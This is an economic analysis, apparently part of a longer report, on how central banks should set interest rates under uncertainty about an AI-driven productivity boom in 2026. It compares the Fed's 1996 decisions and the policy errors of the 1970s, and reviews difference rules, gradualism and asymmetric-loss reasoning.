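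The timing suggests that AI investment did not start the productivity recovery. *Productivity and Employment*, a Money and Banking commentary on Warsh's task force, observes that output per hour picked up after 2023, while AI-related investment jumped only after 2024. The Cleveland Fed's economists think repaired supply chains may have produced some of the earlier gains, and those can't be repeated. AI could still have contributed to the early gains through software that firms were already using, or added to the more recent growth.

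### The odds of a high-growth period

Musalem's May estimate of a 25% chance of a high-growth period was for the first quarter of 2026. His staff calculated it with a method that James Kahn and Robert Rich developed in 2007. The method assumes that productivity growth switches between two long-lasting states, and estimates the average growth rate in each from historical data. In the Cleveland Fed's version, these averages are 1.3% and 3.0% a year. The method also uses real wages and consumption, both measured relative to hours worked, because they should follow productivity in the long run. It then calculates the probability that the recent data came from the faster state.

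| Estimate | Data up to | Probability of a high-growth period |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Fed, Kahn and Rich method | Q3 2024 | 41% |
| San Francisco Fed, labour productivity | Q4 2025 | 57% |
| San Francisco Fed, TFP | Q4 2025 | 21% |
| Musalem's staff, Kahn and Rich method | Q1 2026 | 25% |

The middle two estimates come from the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), which uses a similar model. Labour productivity has grown faster than total factor productivity, so the paper concludes that workers have better tools but the economy has not yet become much more efficient at using them.

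Musalem's staff made their estimate after two weak quarters, and the third-quarter surge would probably raise it. A simplified calculation shows how far one good year could move it:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood of this growth in the fast state ÷ its likelihood in the slow state)

If yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, growth of 3% is about 1.9 times as likely in the fast state as in the slow one. One year of 3% growth would then raise the probability of the fast state from 25% to 39%, and a second would raise it to 55%. A year at the current rate of 2.4% would raise it from 25% to only 29%. The real method uses more data, but the Cleveland Fed found that it still took about two years to detect the shifts of 1997 and 2005.

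The method could also miss a boom that mainly benefits the owners of AI, because it treats weak pay as evidence against faster productivity growth. Hourly wages rose only 3% in the year to November, less than prices. In the 1990s, productivity and real pay rose together. If AI raises output while holding pay down, a model built on that relationship will underestimate productivity growth.

The San Francisco Fed found a parallel with the 1990s by running its model with data only up to 1997. The probability of a high-growth period was rising but well short of certainty, and the signal was stronger from labour productivity than from total factor productivity, as it is now. The test used revised data, so economists at the time would have been even less sure. The San Francisco Fed calls the parallel a reason for cautious optimism.

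It is a fairly weak reason, since a mixed signal preceded a boom in the case they chose. The Kahn and Rich method also gave ambiguous readings in the mid-1980s and early 1990s, and false alarms around the 2007–2009 recession.

### Gains that the statistics may hide

In 1996 the first official estimates understated productivity growth, and Greenspan believed they missed services that customers were already receiving. Today's estimates may instead be wrong because statisticians count much of what firms spend on retraining and reorganising for AI as an ordinary cost rather than as investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed how this produces the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity is too low at first and too high later.

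Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a day. The firm takes ten of them off production to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units while the payroll stays at 100, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If the redesign work is worth ten units a day, the firm's true output is still 100. When the ten employees return, the new system lets each employee make 1.2 units a day. Measured productivity rises from 0.9 to 1.2, a gain of a third, but the true gain is 20%.

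This bias affects growth rates only while firms are increasing or reducing such spending. The Cleveland Fed notes that a constant understatement would not change when its model detects a new trend, but an understatement that had grown since 2005 could hide one. The delay may also be long, as American productivity slowed for more than 20 years after the computer revolution began in the 1970s.

The J-curve is a weaker argument for patience on interest rates than Greenspan's measurement argument was. The ten hidden units in the example are improvements in the firm's organisation, which customers cannot buy. Until the reorganisation is finished, the firm has fewer goods to sell and still pays all its employees. A central bank that believes in the J-curve can expect lower inflation later, but has no reason to think the economy has more goods to sell now. The argument is also hard to test, because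 productivity growth would be weak at first whether AI eventually succeeded or failed.

### Where the two booms are alike

In both the 1990s and 2026, firms invested heavily in a general-purpose technology, investors bid up technology shares, and companies reported gains before they were clear in the national figures. According to Money and Banking, AI-related investment added about one percentage point to growth in early 2026, just short of the same category's peak contribution in 1999. The category includes all information equipment, software and research in both years, so much of the spending has nothing to do with AI. By this measure, 2026 looks much more like 1999, when the Fed was raising rates, than 1996.

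The company-level evidence is broader than Greenspan's conversations with manufacturers. The St. Louis Fed reports that productivity seems to have risen in occupations where people use AI more. Its economists estimated that workers used AI in 1.3% to 5.4% of their hours in late 2024, and experts expect that share to reach about 18% by 2030. If workers are a third more productive in the hours they use AI, that increase would add about 0.7 to 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, assuming firms turn all the saved time into output.

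### Displacement and faster innovation

Computers also replaced workers in the 1990s, but unemployment fell to 4% and real pay rose. Economists disagree about whether AI has reduced employment so far. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen first found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, and put the gap at 19% in August 2026. Other researchers found little change in the mix of occupations, or found that AI mostly changes the tasks within existing jobs. A New York Fed survey suggests that firms are hiring less but not planning mass layoffs. Young people who can't find a first job may stop looking, so weaker hiring may not raise unemployment much.

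Between October 2025 and February 2026, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists what they expected under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. According to a summary in Money and Banking, the economists' unemployment forecasts differed little among the three scenarios, but they expected labour's share of income to fall several points further under rapid progress than under slow progress. A central bank that relied on unemployment to detect the effects of AI could therefore miss them for years.

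AI might also speed up invention. In the rapid scenario, AI completes years of research in days, and the median economist surveyed expected productivity to be growing at 4% a year by 2050, compared with 2% under slow progress. The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, though AI has advanced a great deal since they answered.

A growth rate that keeps rising is much harder to track than the single shift of the 1990s. A statistical filter with the gain of 0.115 that Edge and colleagues used eventually catches up with a one-time change. If trend growth instead rose by 0.1 percentage points every year, the filter's estimate would settle almost 0.8 percentage points too low.

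Disagreement about what AI's capabilities would do to the economy explained about 16% of the variation in economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, while disagreement about the capabilities themselves explained only a tiny fraction. Better forecasts of the technology would therefore not settle how AI will affect growth.

### Central banks that import the boom

The European Central Bank made AI a central subject of its annual forum in Sintra from 29 June to 1 July. Its president, Christine Lagarde, appeared on a panel with Warsh, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England and Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada. Most policymakers there agreed that cutting rates in anticipation of productivity gains would be risky while demand was strong, according to The Next Web's *AI's hopes and fears take over the world's big central-bank gathering* (2026).

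That reasoning fits the United States better than Europe. Lagarde acknowledged that Europe lags in AI investment and in companies developing the technology. She also said that Europe and the United States were "sort of hostage to each other" in making progress. The consultancy Capital Economics expected euro-zone productivity growth to remain slow. In August its economists found little sign that AI was raising output or productivity in Canada, although IT investment was accelerating.

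A country that imports AI gets a smaller boost to demand. If its firms spend an extra 1% of GDP on data centres and buy four fifths of the equipment abroad, spending on domestic output rises by only 0.2% of GDP. Fewer of its residents also have gains on technology shares to spend. If its companies then used AI well, productivity could rise with less inflation before the gains arrived, and its central bank would have a better case than the Fed for holding rates steady.

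But such a country still pays world prices for chips, electronics and energy. These costs raise inflation and reduce real incomes at the same time, and raising interest rates doesn't increase the supply of memory chips. Part of the productivity gain also goes abroad as fees. If a European company pays €40 for an American AI service that saves it €100 in labour costs, European incomes rise by only €60.

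American AI firms borrow from savers around the world, which can raise r* in countries where productivity has not improved. If the ECB keeps its rate low while the Fed raises its own, the euro will probably fall, making dollar-priced imports more expensive in the euro area.

The 1996 precedent comes from the United States, which was home to most of the leading technology companies and whose firms already used their products widely. A European central bank would need evidence of similar gains from adoption before relying on that precedent. The Bank of Italy has begun talks with large AI developers in the hope of raising Italy's chronically low productivity.

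## The error of the 1970s and methods for setting rates under uncertainty

In the 1970s American policymakers overestimated what the economy could produce and kept interest rates too low, the mistake that Greenspan's critics feared in 1996. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002) measured the mistake by reconstructing the figures that officials had each quarter from late 1968 to 1979.

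John Taylor had applied his rule to the 1970s and found that it would have set much higher rates than the Fed did, which suggested that following it would have prevented the inflation. But Taylor used revised data, and when Orphanides, then an economist at the Fed's Board, put the original figures into the same rule, it gave rates close to the ones the Fed had actually set.

| Official assumption | Growth of potential output | Natural unemployment |
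|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4.3% | 4% |
| 1977 | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| 1979 | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| In hindsight | 2.8% (average growth of output, 1970–98) | About 6% |

The 1970 assumption was understandable, since output had grown by 4.2% a year over the previous two decades. Peter Clark, who worked on the later revisions, recalled "very little disagreement about the estimates themselves" among researchers before 1975. But errors in growth estimates accumulate. An economist who assumes 4.3% a year when the true rate is 2.8% will overestimate potential output by about 7.5% after five years. Williams notes that White House estimates of trend productivity growth did not fall sharply until 1979, many years after the slowdown began.

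Orphanides finds that officials overestimated the shortfall of output from potential by about two percentage points in 1969 and by more than ten in 1975. Taylor's rule gives this shortfall a weight of one half, so the errors lowered its recommended policy rate by about one point in 1969 and more than five in 1975. Early inflation figures were also more than a point too low in the two years before prices rose sharply in 1974, which lowered the rule's rate by roughly another 1.5 points.

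As much as half of the 1975 error arose because statisticians underestimated actual output after the recession. In the 1990s Greenspan also thought statisticians were missing output, and he took this as a sign of extra capacity. But in 1975 economists estimated potential output separately, so the missing output meant the economy had less slack than the Fed believed. Distrust of the output figures is therefore not in itself a reason for lower rates.

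These estimates affected votes. In August 1970, with inflation above 4%, the FOMC split six to six over whether to ease policy. One governor argued that without further easing, output would be 5.5% to 6% below potential by the following spring, and the Committee eased.

### How much of the inflation the error explains

By Orphanides's rule of thumb, a lasting six-point error in the output gap under Taylor's rule leaves inflation six points above target, at 8% instead of 2%. In the 1970s economists thought that one point of unemployment corresponded to about three points of output, so officials would make an error that large if they put the natural rate of unemployment at 4% when it was 6%.

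American consumer prices rose by an average of about 7% a year over the decade, by the figures in Nelson (2004), *The Great Inflation of the Seventies*. This calculation would account for all of that rise and leave nothing for oil prices to explain. The rule of thumb describes where inflation would settle if nobody ever corrected the error, and officials were slowly correcting theirs. The calculation also assumes a natural rate of 6% in 1970, which economists still dispute. *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (Orphanides and Williams, 2002) surveys later estimates, which range from 4.2% to 6.5%, and their median of 5% would make the error half as large.

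Orphanides and Williams (John Williams now heads the New York Fed) also simulated the path of inflation. In their simulation, the natural rates of unemployment and interest both rose by 1.5 percentage points over two and a half years. The central bank recognized the change at the historical pace, and its estimates were wrong by about one point at worst. Under Taylor's original rule, inflation peaked three points above target. That is a serious failure, but actual US inflation was much higher, reaching 11% in 1974 and again in 1979.

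*UK Inflation in the 1970s and 1980s* attributes between 3.0 and 7.1 percentage points of Britain's average inflation in the 1970s to the same kind of mistake, misjudging the economy's capacity. Inflation averaged about 12.6%, so that is between about a quarter and a little over half of it.

Nelson thinks the main cause was a mistaken theory of inflation. Officials blamed unions, oil producers and bad harvests, so they didn't expect interest rates to help much. He quotes the director of the Cost of Living Council, the agency that ran wage and price controls, who admitted in 1974 that "we just don't know how to control inflation". Using revised data, Nelson finds that the Fed raised its policy rate by only about half a point for each extra point of inflation, so the real rate fell as inflation rose. But he also reports that Orphanides, using the figures and forecasts the Fed had at the time,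 estimated the response at 1.64 points. By that estimate, the Fed responded strongly to the inflation it expected, but its forecasts were wrong.

The two explanations are compatible, and Nelson accepts misjudged capacity as a supplement to his own. If inflation rises while a central bank believes the economy has plenty of slack, the bank ought to doubt its estimate of slack. But a bank that blames oil and unions for the inflation has no reason to doubt the estimate, so the mistaken theory of inflation may explain why the mistaken estimates lasted so long.

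Levin and Taylor (2009), in *Falling Behind the Curve*, add that the public's long-run inflation expectations rose markedly between 1965 and 1969, and rose again at an alarming pace after 1977. The errors of the early 1970s therefore harmed an economy in which the public already expected higher inflation.

The case for lower rates that Warsh made before he took office carried a similar risk. It required a natural unemployment rate 1.4 points below the FOMC's estimate. If the Committee had accepted that figure and been wrong, the error would have been comparable to the error of one or two points in 1970. Under the simple policy rule, an uncorrected error of 1.4 points leaves inflation 2.8 points above target.

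### Small steps

In 1967 the economist William Brainard gave a mathematical reason for caution. Suppose a one-point rise in the policy rate lowers inflation by k points on average, but the true effect varies around that average with a standard deviation of s. A larger rise brings expected inflation closer to target but also makes the result less predictable. If the central bank wants to minimise the average squared miss, it should make only part of the move that would be right if it knew the effect exactly:

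share of the full move = k² ÷ (k² + s²)

If s is half of k, the central bank should make 80% of the full move. If s equals k, it should make half.

This approach would not have justified holding rates steady in 1996. With the staff's estimate of natural unemployment, the simple rule gave a policy rate of 6.05%, 0.8 points above the actual rate. Brainard's formula, with s at half of k, reduces the increase to 0.64 points. A gradualist who trusted the staff's estimate would have voted with Stern for a small rise and expected to vote for another later.

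Brainard's formula also deals with a different kind of uncertainty from the one AI mainly creates. It applies when a central bank doesn't know how strongly its rate affects the economy. If the bank knows this but is unsure of the natural rates, the standard result is that it should respond in full to its best estimate of them. AI might make the effect of interest rates less certain too, for example if firms competing for a dominant position keep building regardless of borrowing costs. But Aldasoro and colleagues base their advice to move gradually on doubts about the natural rates, so it needs a justification other than Brainard's formula.

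A central bank may not know how unreliable its best estimate is. Orphanides and Williams find that underestimating this unreliability does much more harm than overestimating it. They conclude that the bank should act as if its estimates were worse than they appear, by responding less to unemployment and changing its interest rate more smoothly.

Caution can do harm when high inflation tends to persist. Suppose inflation is one point too high and the central bank does nothing. If half of the excess carries over from each year to the next, the excess adds up to two points over time. If nine tenths carries over, it adds up to ten. A central bank that thinks the two cases equally likely should expect a total of six points, but it would expect only 3.3 if it simply assumed the average carry-over of seven tenths. Uncertainty about how long inflation will last is therefore a reason to act more firmly.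 In his 2018 speech, Powell made an exception to gradualism for times when the public might stop expecting low inflation.

That exception may apply in 2026. Inflation has been above target for more than five years, and Musalem warned in May that longer-term expectations were rising slowly. In 1996 inflation was steady and core inflation was falling, so small rate changes, or none, carried less risk.

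### Rules that need no natural rates

Orphanides and Williams propose a way to do without the estimates altogether. Their "difference rule" sets the change in the policy rate instead of its level:

change in policy rate = 0.35 × (inflation − target) − 5.96 × (change in unemployment)

The changes are from one quarter to the next. Neither r* nor the natural rate of unemployment appears in this rule, so a wrong estimate of either can't affect the result. When unemployment is steady, the policy rate keeps moving until inflation is back at target. Under the simple rule used so far, by contrast, a lasting error of 0.75 points leaves inflation stuck at 3.5%.

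The two economists tested the rule in three models of the American economy, which differ in how people form their expectations. They compared it with a more elaborate version of Taylor's rule, designed for a central bank that knows the natural rates. They scored each rule by how far inflation and unemployment strayed from their goals and how much the policy rate fluctuated, with lower scores being better.

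| How people form expectations | Difference rule | Taylor-type rule, natural rates known | Taylor-type rule, usual errors | Taylor-type rule, errors twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly by looking ahead | 1.46 | 1.23 | 4.71 | 15.16 |
| Mostly by looking ahead | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| Mostly by looking back | 5.13 | 2.19 | 2.53 | 3.54 |

In the first two models, the difference rule performs almost as well as other rules when the natural rates are known, and better when the central bank makes errors of the usual size in estimating them. It does badly in the third model, where people expect inflation to continue as before. Much of its success comes from households and investors understanding the rule and reacting to rate changes in advance.

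In simulations of the 1970s, the difference rule can't prevent the first rise in inflation but brings inflation down much sooner. Orphanides and Williams (2011), in *Monetary Policy Mistakes and the Evolution of Inflation Expectations*, find that the rule would have made that decade almost as stable as the calm period after the mid-1980s. For the 1990s, their 2002 paper simulates a fall of 1.5 percentage points in the natural rate of unemployment. A central bank that relies on its own estimates of that rate, which adjust slowly, keeps policy so tight that inflation falls by almost six percentage points. Under the difference rule, the outcome is much closer to what happened in the 1990s.

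Janet Yellen, by then a former Fed governor, found this claim "perplexing" in a comment published with the 2002 paper. The rule raises rates whenever unemployment falls, and unemployment fell for most of the decade. She calculated that the rule would have taken the policy rate above 10% by 1996. She admitted that this calculation was a little unfair, because the economy would have slowed along the way and the rule would have raised rates by less.

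In the third quarter of 1996, inflation was about one percentage point above today's target, and unemployment averaged roughly 0.2 points lower than in the second quarter. The difference rule gives a rate increase of about 1.5 points for that quarter alone. The mildest version that Orphanides and Williams list gives more than half a point, while the Committee was debating a quarter-point increase. The rule would probably have avoided the deflation in their simulation, but it would have raised rates when Greenspan chose to wait.

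Yellen also recognised the reasoning from her own experience. In the winter of 1994–95 her colleagues meant to keep raising rates until they saw signs of a slowdown. Because changes in interest rates take many months to affect the economy, she feared they would go too far. Taylor's rule reassured her because it gave a level at which to stop, around 6%, which a difference rule does not provide.

The rule is not quite free of assumptions about the natural rate either. Gregory Mankiw of Harvard pointed out in the discussion of the paper that, with a slight change, the rule compares unemployment with its own recent average, a crude estimate of the natural rate. This could matter a great deal with AI. If the displacement of workers raised both natural and actual unemployment by 0.1 points a quarter, the rule would subtract 0.6 points from the policy rate each quarter, as though demand were weak.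 The rule's inflation term would cancel this cut only if inflation were 1.7 points above target.

The rule can also mislead in the other direction. At October's core inflation of 3.3%, it raises the policy rate by about 0.45 percentage points a quarter when unemployment is steady. If unemployment fell by a further 0.1 percentage points because people gave up looking for work, as seems to have happened in November, the increase would more than double.

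### Ignoring unemployment until it is far from normal

Laurence Meyer, who doubted Greenspan in 1996, later developed another method with Eric Swanson and Volker Wieland. As Yellen's comment summarises it, a central bank that is unsure of the natural rate of unemployment should respond less to unemployment and more to inflation. But it should respond strongly once unemployment falls below the whole range of plausible natural rates, without waiting for prices to rise.

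Unemployment slightly below the best estimate of its natural rate may only mean that the estimate is wrong, but this becomes less likely the further unemployment falls. Suppose, with invented weights, that a central bank puts natural unemployment at 5.75%, give or take one point. It raises its policy rate by 0.2 points for each point that unemployment falls below 5.75%, down to 4.75%, and by 2 points for each further point. Unemployment of 5.1%, as in August 1996, would then add 0.13 points to the policy rate, while unemployment of 4%, as in 2000, would add 1.7 points.

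Meyer thought this described what the Fed had done. It tolerated falling unemployment until mid-1999, when unemployment crossed the threshold, and then began to raise interest rates ahead of inflation.

How soon a committee raises rates depends on the width of the range it uses. Unemployment was already below the staff's range in August 1996, so a committee that used that range as its threshold would have raised rates at once. Statistical studies support a much wider range. Orphanides and Williams cite margins of error of one to two points on either side of an estimate.

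The threshold may also move. The Philadelphia Fed asks professional forecasters for their estimates of the natural rate each summer.

| Year | Lowest forecaster | Median forecaster | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 5.0% | 5.65% | 5.1% (August) |
| 1997 | 4.5% | 5.25% | 4.7% (December) |
| 2000 | 4.0% | 4.5% | About 4% |

The lowest estimate fell about as fast as unemployment did, so if a central bank had used it as the threshold, unemployment would hardly ever have crossed it. The forecasters may have been learning that the natural rate had dropped. Alice Rivlin, who had thought 5.5% was the lowest sustainable unemployment rate, recalled that many Committee members came to believe the natural rate had dropped. But people who lower their estimate whenever unemployment falls without a rise in inflation would also lower it in the early stages of a real overheating, before prices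 respond.

Unemployment in 2026 is only just below the FOMC's estimate of the natural rate. Under this method, the Committee would therefore pay little attention to unemployment and respond to inflation, which means higher interest rates. The danger is that AI could move the whole range. If AI had already displaced enough workers to raise the natural rate to 5.5%, unemployment of 4% would be a sign of serious overheating, and the Committee would be ignoring it.

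### Insurance against the worst outcome

Greenspan described his approach as risk management. According to Anderson and Kliesen, he thought a central bank seldom knows even the odds of the outcomes it faces. He thought it should gather as much information as it can, estimate rough probabilities, and act aggressively to protect the economy from the worst possibilities, even unlikely ones. The main examples were deflation and depression. The last rate cut of 1998 fits this description well.

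It fits 1996 less well, because the Committee saw no imminent disaster. Risk management supports the decision to hold rates only because most members had already judged inflation to be a smaller danger than a surprise rate increase. Stern, who judged the opposite, could have used the same method to argue for an increase.

Anderson and Kliesen describe the Committee's responses to productivity as little more than "ad hoc attempts" at risk management. Outsiders can't check a method when nobody writes down how likely each outcome is and how much harm it would do. Such a method also tends to give most weight to the disaster policymakers remember best, so a committee that worries about depression will keep rates low, while one that remembers the 1970s will raise them.

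In 2026 policymakers face two severe risks that call for opposite policies. Higher rates protect against a loss of confidence in the 2% target, but they could also cause AI shares to fall and create trouble for firms that have borrowed to build data centres. Lower rates would support those firms but risk more inflation.

### Two errors with unequal costs

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a central bank must hold or raise its rate without knowing whether a productivity boom has created enough capacity to make the present rate right. If the boom is real, the bank should hold, and raising the rate would destroy jobs needlessly, a loss of 2. Otherwise it should raise the rate, because holding would add one point to inflation.

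The cost of that extra inflation depends on where inflation starts, if the harm grows with the square of the distance from target, as economists commonly assume. Starting at target, one more point costs 1. Starting 1.5 points above, it takes the distance from 1.5 to 2.5, and the cost is 2.5² − 1.5² = 4. Holding is the better choice when

probability of a real boom > cost of holding wrongly ÷ (cost of holding wrongly + cost of raising wrongly)

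| Inflation at the start | Cost of holding wrongly | Hold if the probability exceeds (raising wrongly costs 2) | Hold if the probability exceeds (raising wrongly costs 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At target | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.5 points above | 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 1.5 points above | 4 | 67% | 50% |

A central bank can hold rates when inflation is at target even if it thinks the boom is probably an illusion, but when inflation is 1.5 points too high, it needs to be fairly confident that the boom is real. Paulson's advice to wait when inflation is at 2%, but not after a long spell above it, follows the same logic. The last row overstates the case for holding, because even an unnecessary rate increase would bring inflation closer to target.

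In 1996 the Fed had no official inflation target, and most members seemed willing to tolerate inflation of about 3% as long as it wasn't rising. If so, the first row comes closest to their position. Greenspan's colleagues only had to think he had perhaps one chance in three of being right, or one in five if they feared a recession more.

The last row is closer to conditions in 2026, since core inflation was 1.3 points above target in October and total inflation was 1.8 points above. Holding the rate would require a much higher probability of a high-growth period than the 25% Musalem estimated in May. It would also require much more than the San Francisco Fed's 57% if the loss from raising wrongly is 2. The relevant probability is probably lower still, because a high-growth period may also raise r* and so doesn't by itself justify the present rate.

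Musalem called his estimate much worse than a coin flip and wanted stronger evidence before basing policy on it. But 50% is the right threshold only when raising rates by mistake and holding them by mistake would do equal harm. With inflation at target and serious harm from a mistaken increase, a 25% probability would have been enough to justify holding rates.

### Restraining demand now and cutting later

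Musalem proposes raising rates while AI adds to demand, then lowering them if productivity gains bring inflation down. This approach assumes that raising rates unnecessarily is easier to correct than wrongly holding them steady. A central bank can reverse the increase by cutting rates. But if it wrongly holds and the public loses faith in the 2% target, restoring that faith may require a recession, as it did after the 1970s.

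The proposal would probably not have led to a rate increase in September 1996. Few people expected a productivity boom, so there was little spending in anticipation of one, and core inflation was already falling. The proposal better fits the conditions of 1999, when shareholders were spending their gains. The Fed did raise rates that year.

But in the 1990s the Fed never carried out the second half of the plan, which was to lower rates once new capacity had made that safe. It cut rates in 1998 because of a financial crisis and in 2001 because the economy was weakening. The decade therefore offers no example of a central bank recognising early enough that new capacity had made lower rates safe. Musalem says he would change his position if the evidence became clear, but he sets no threshold for inflation or productivity growth. The Cleveland Fed's method needs about two years to detect a shift,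 and a central bank that waited that long would keep rates too high in the meantime. Falling inflation might be a quicker signal, but cheaper oil or lower tariffs could also cause it.

The later cut might also be smaller than the first increase. Under the formula drawn from the Chicago Fed's simulations, a fully expected boom of one percentage point a year raises the right policy rate by 1.25 points before the gains arrive, then lowers it by only 0.75 points once they do. AI firms that borrowed hoping credit would become cheap again would still be paying half a point more than before the boom.
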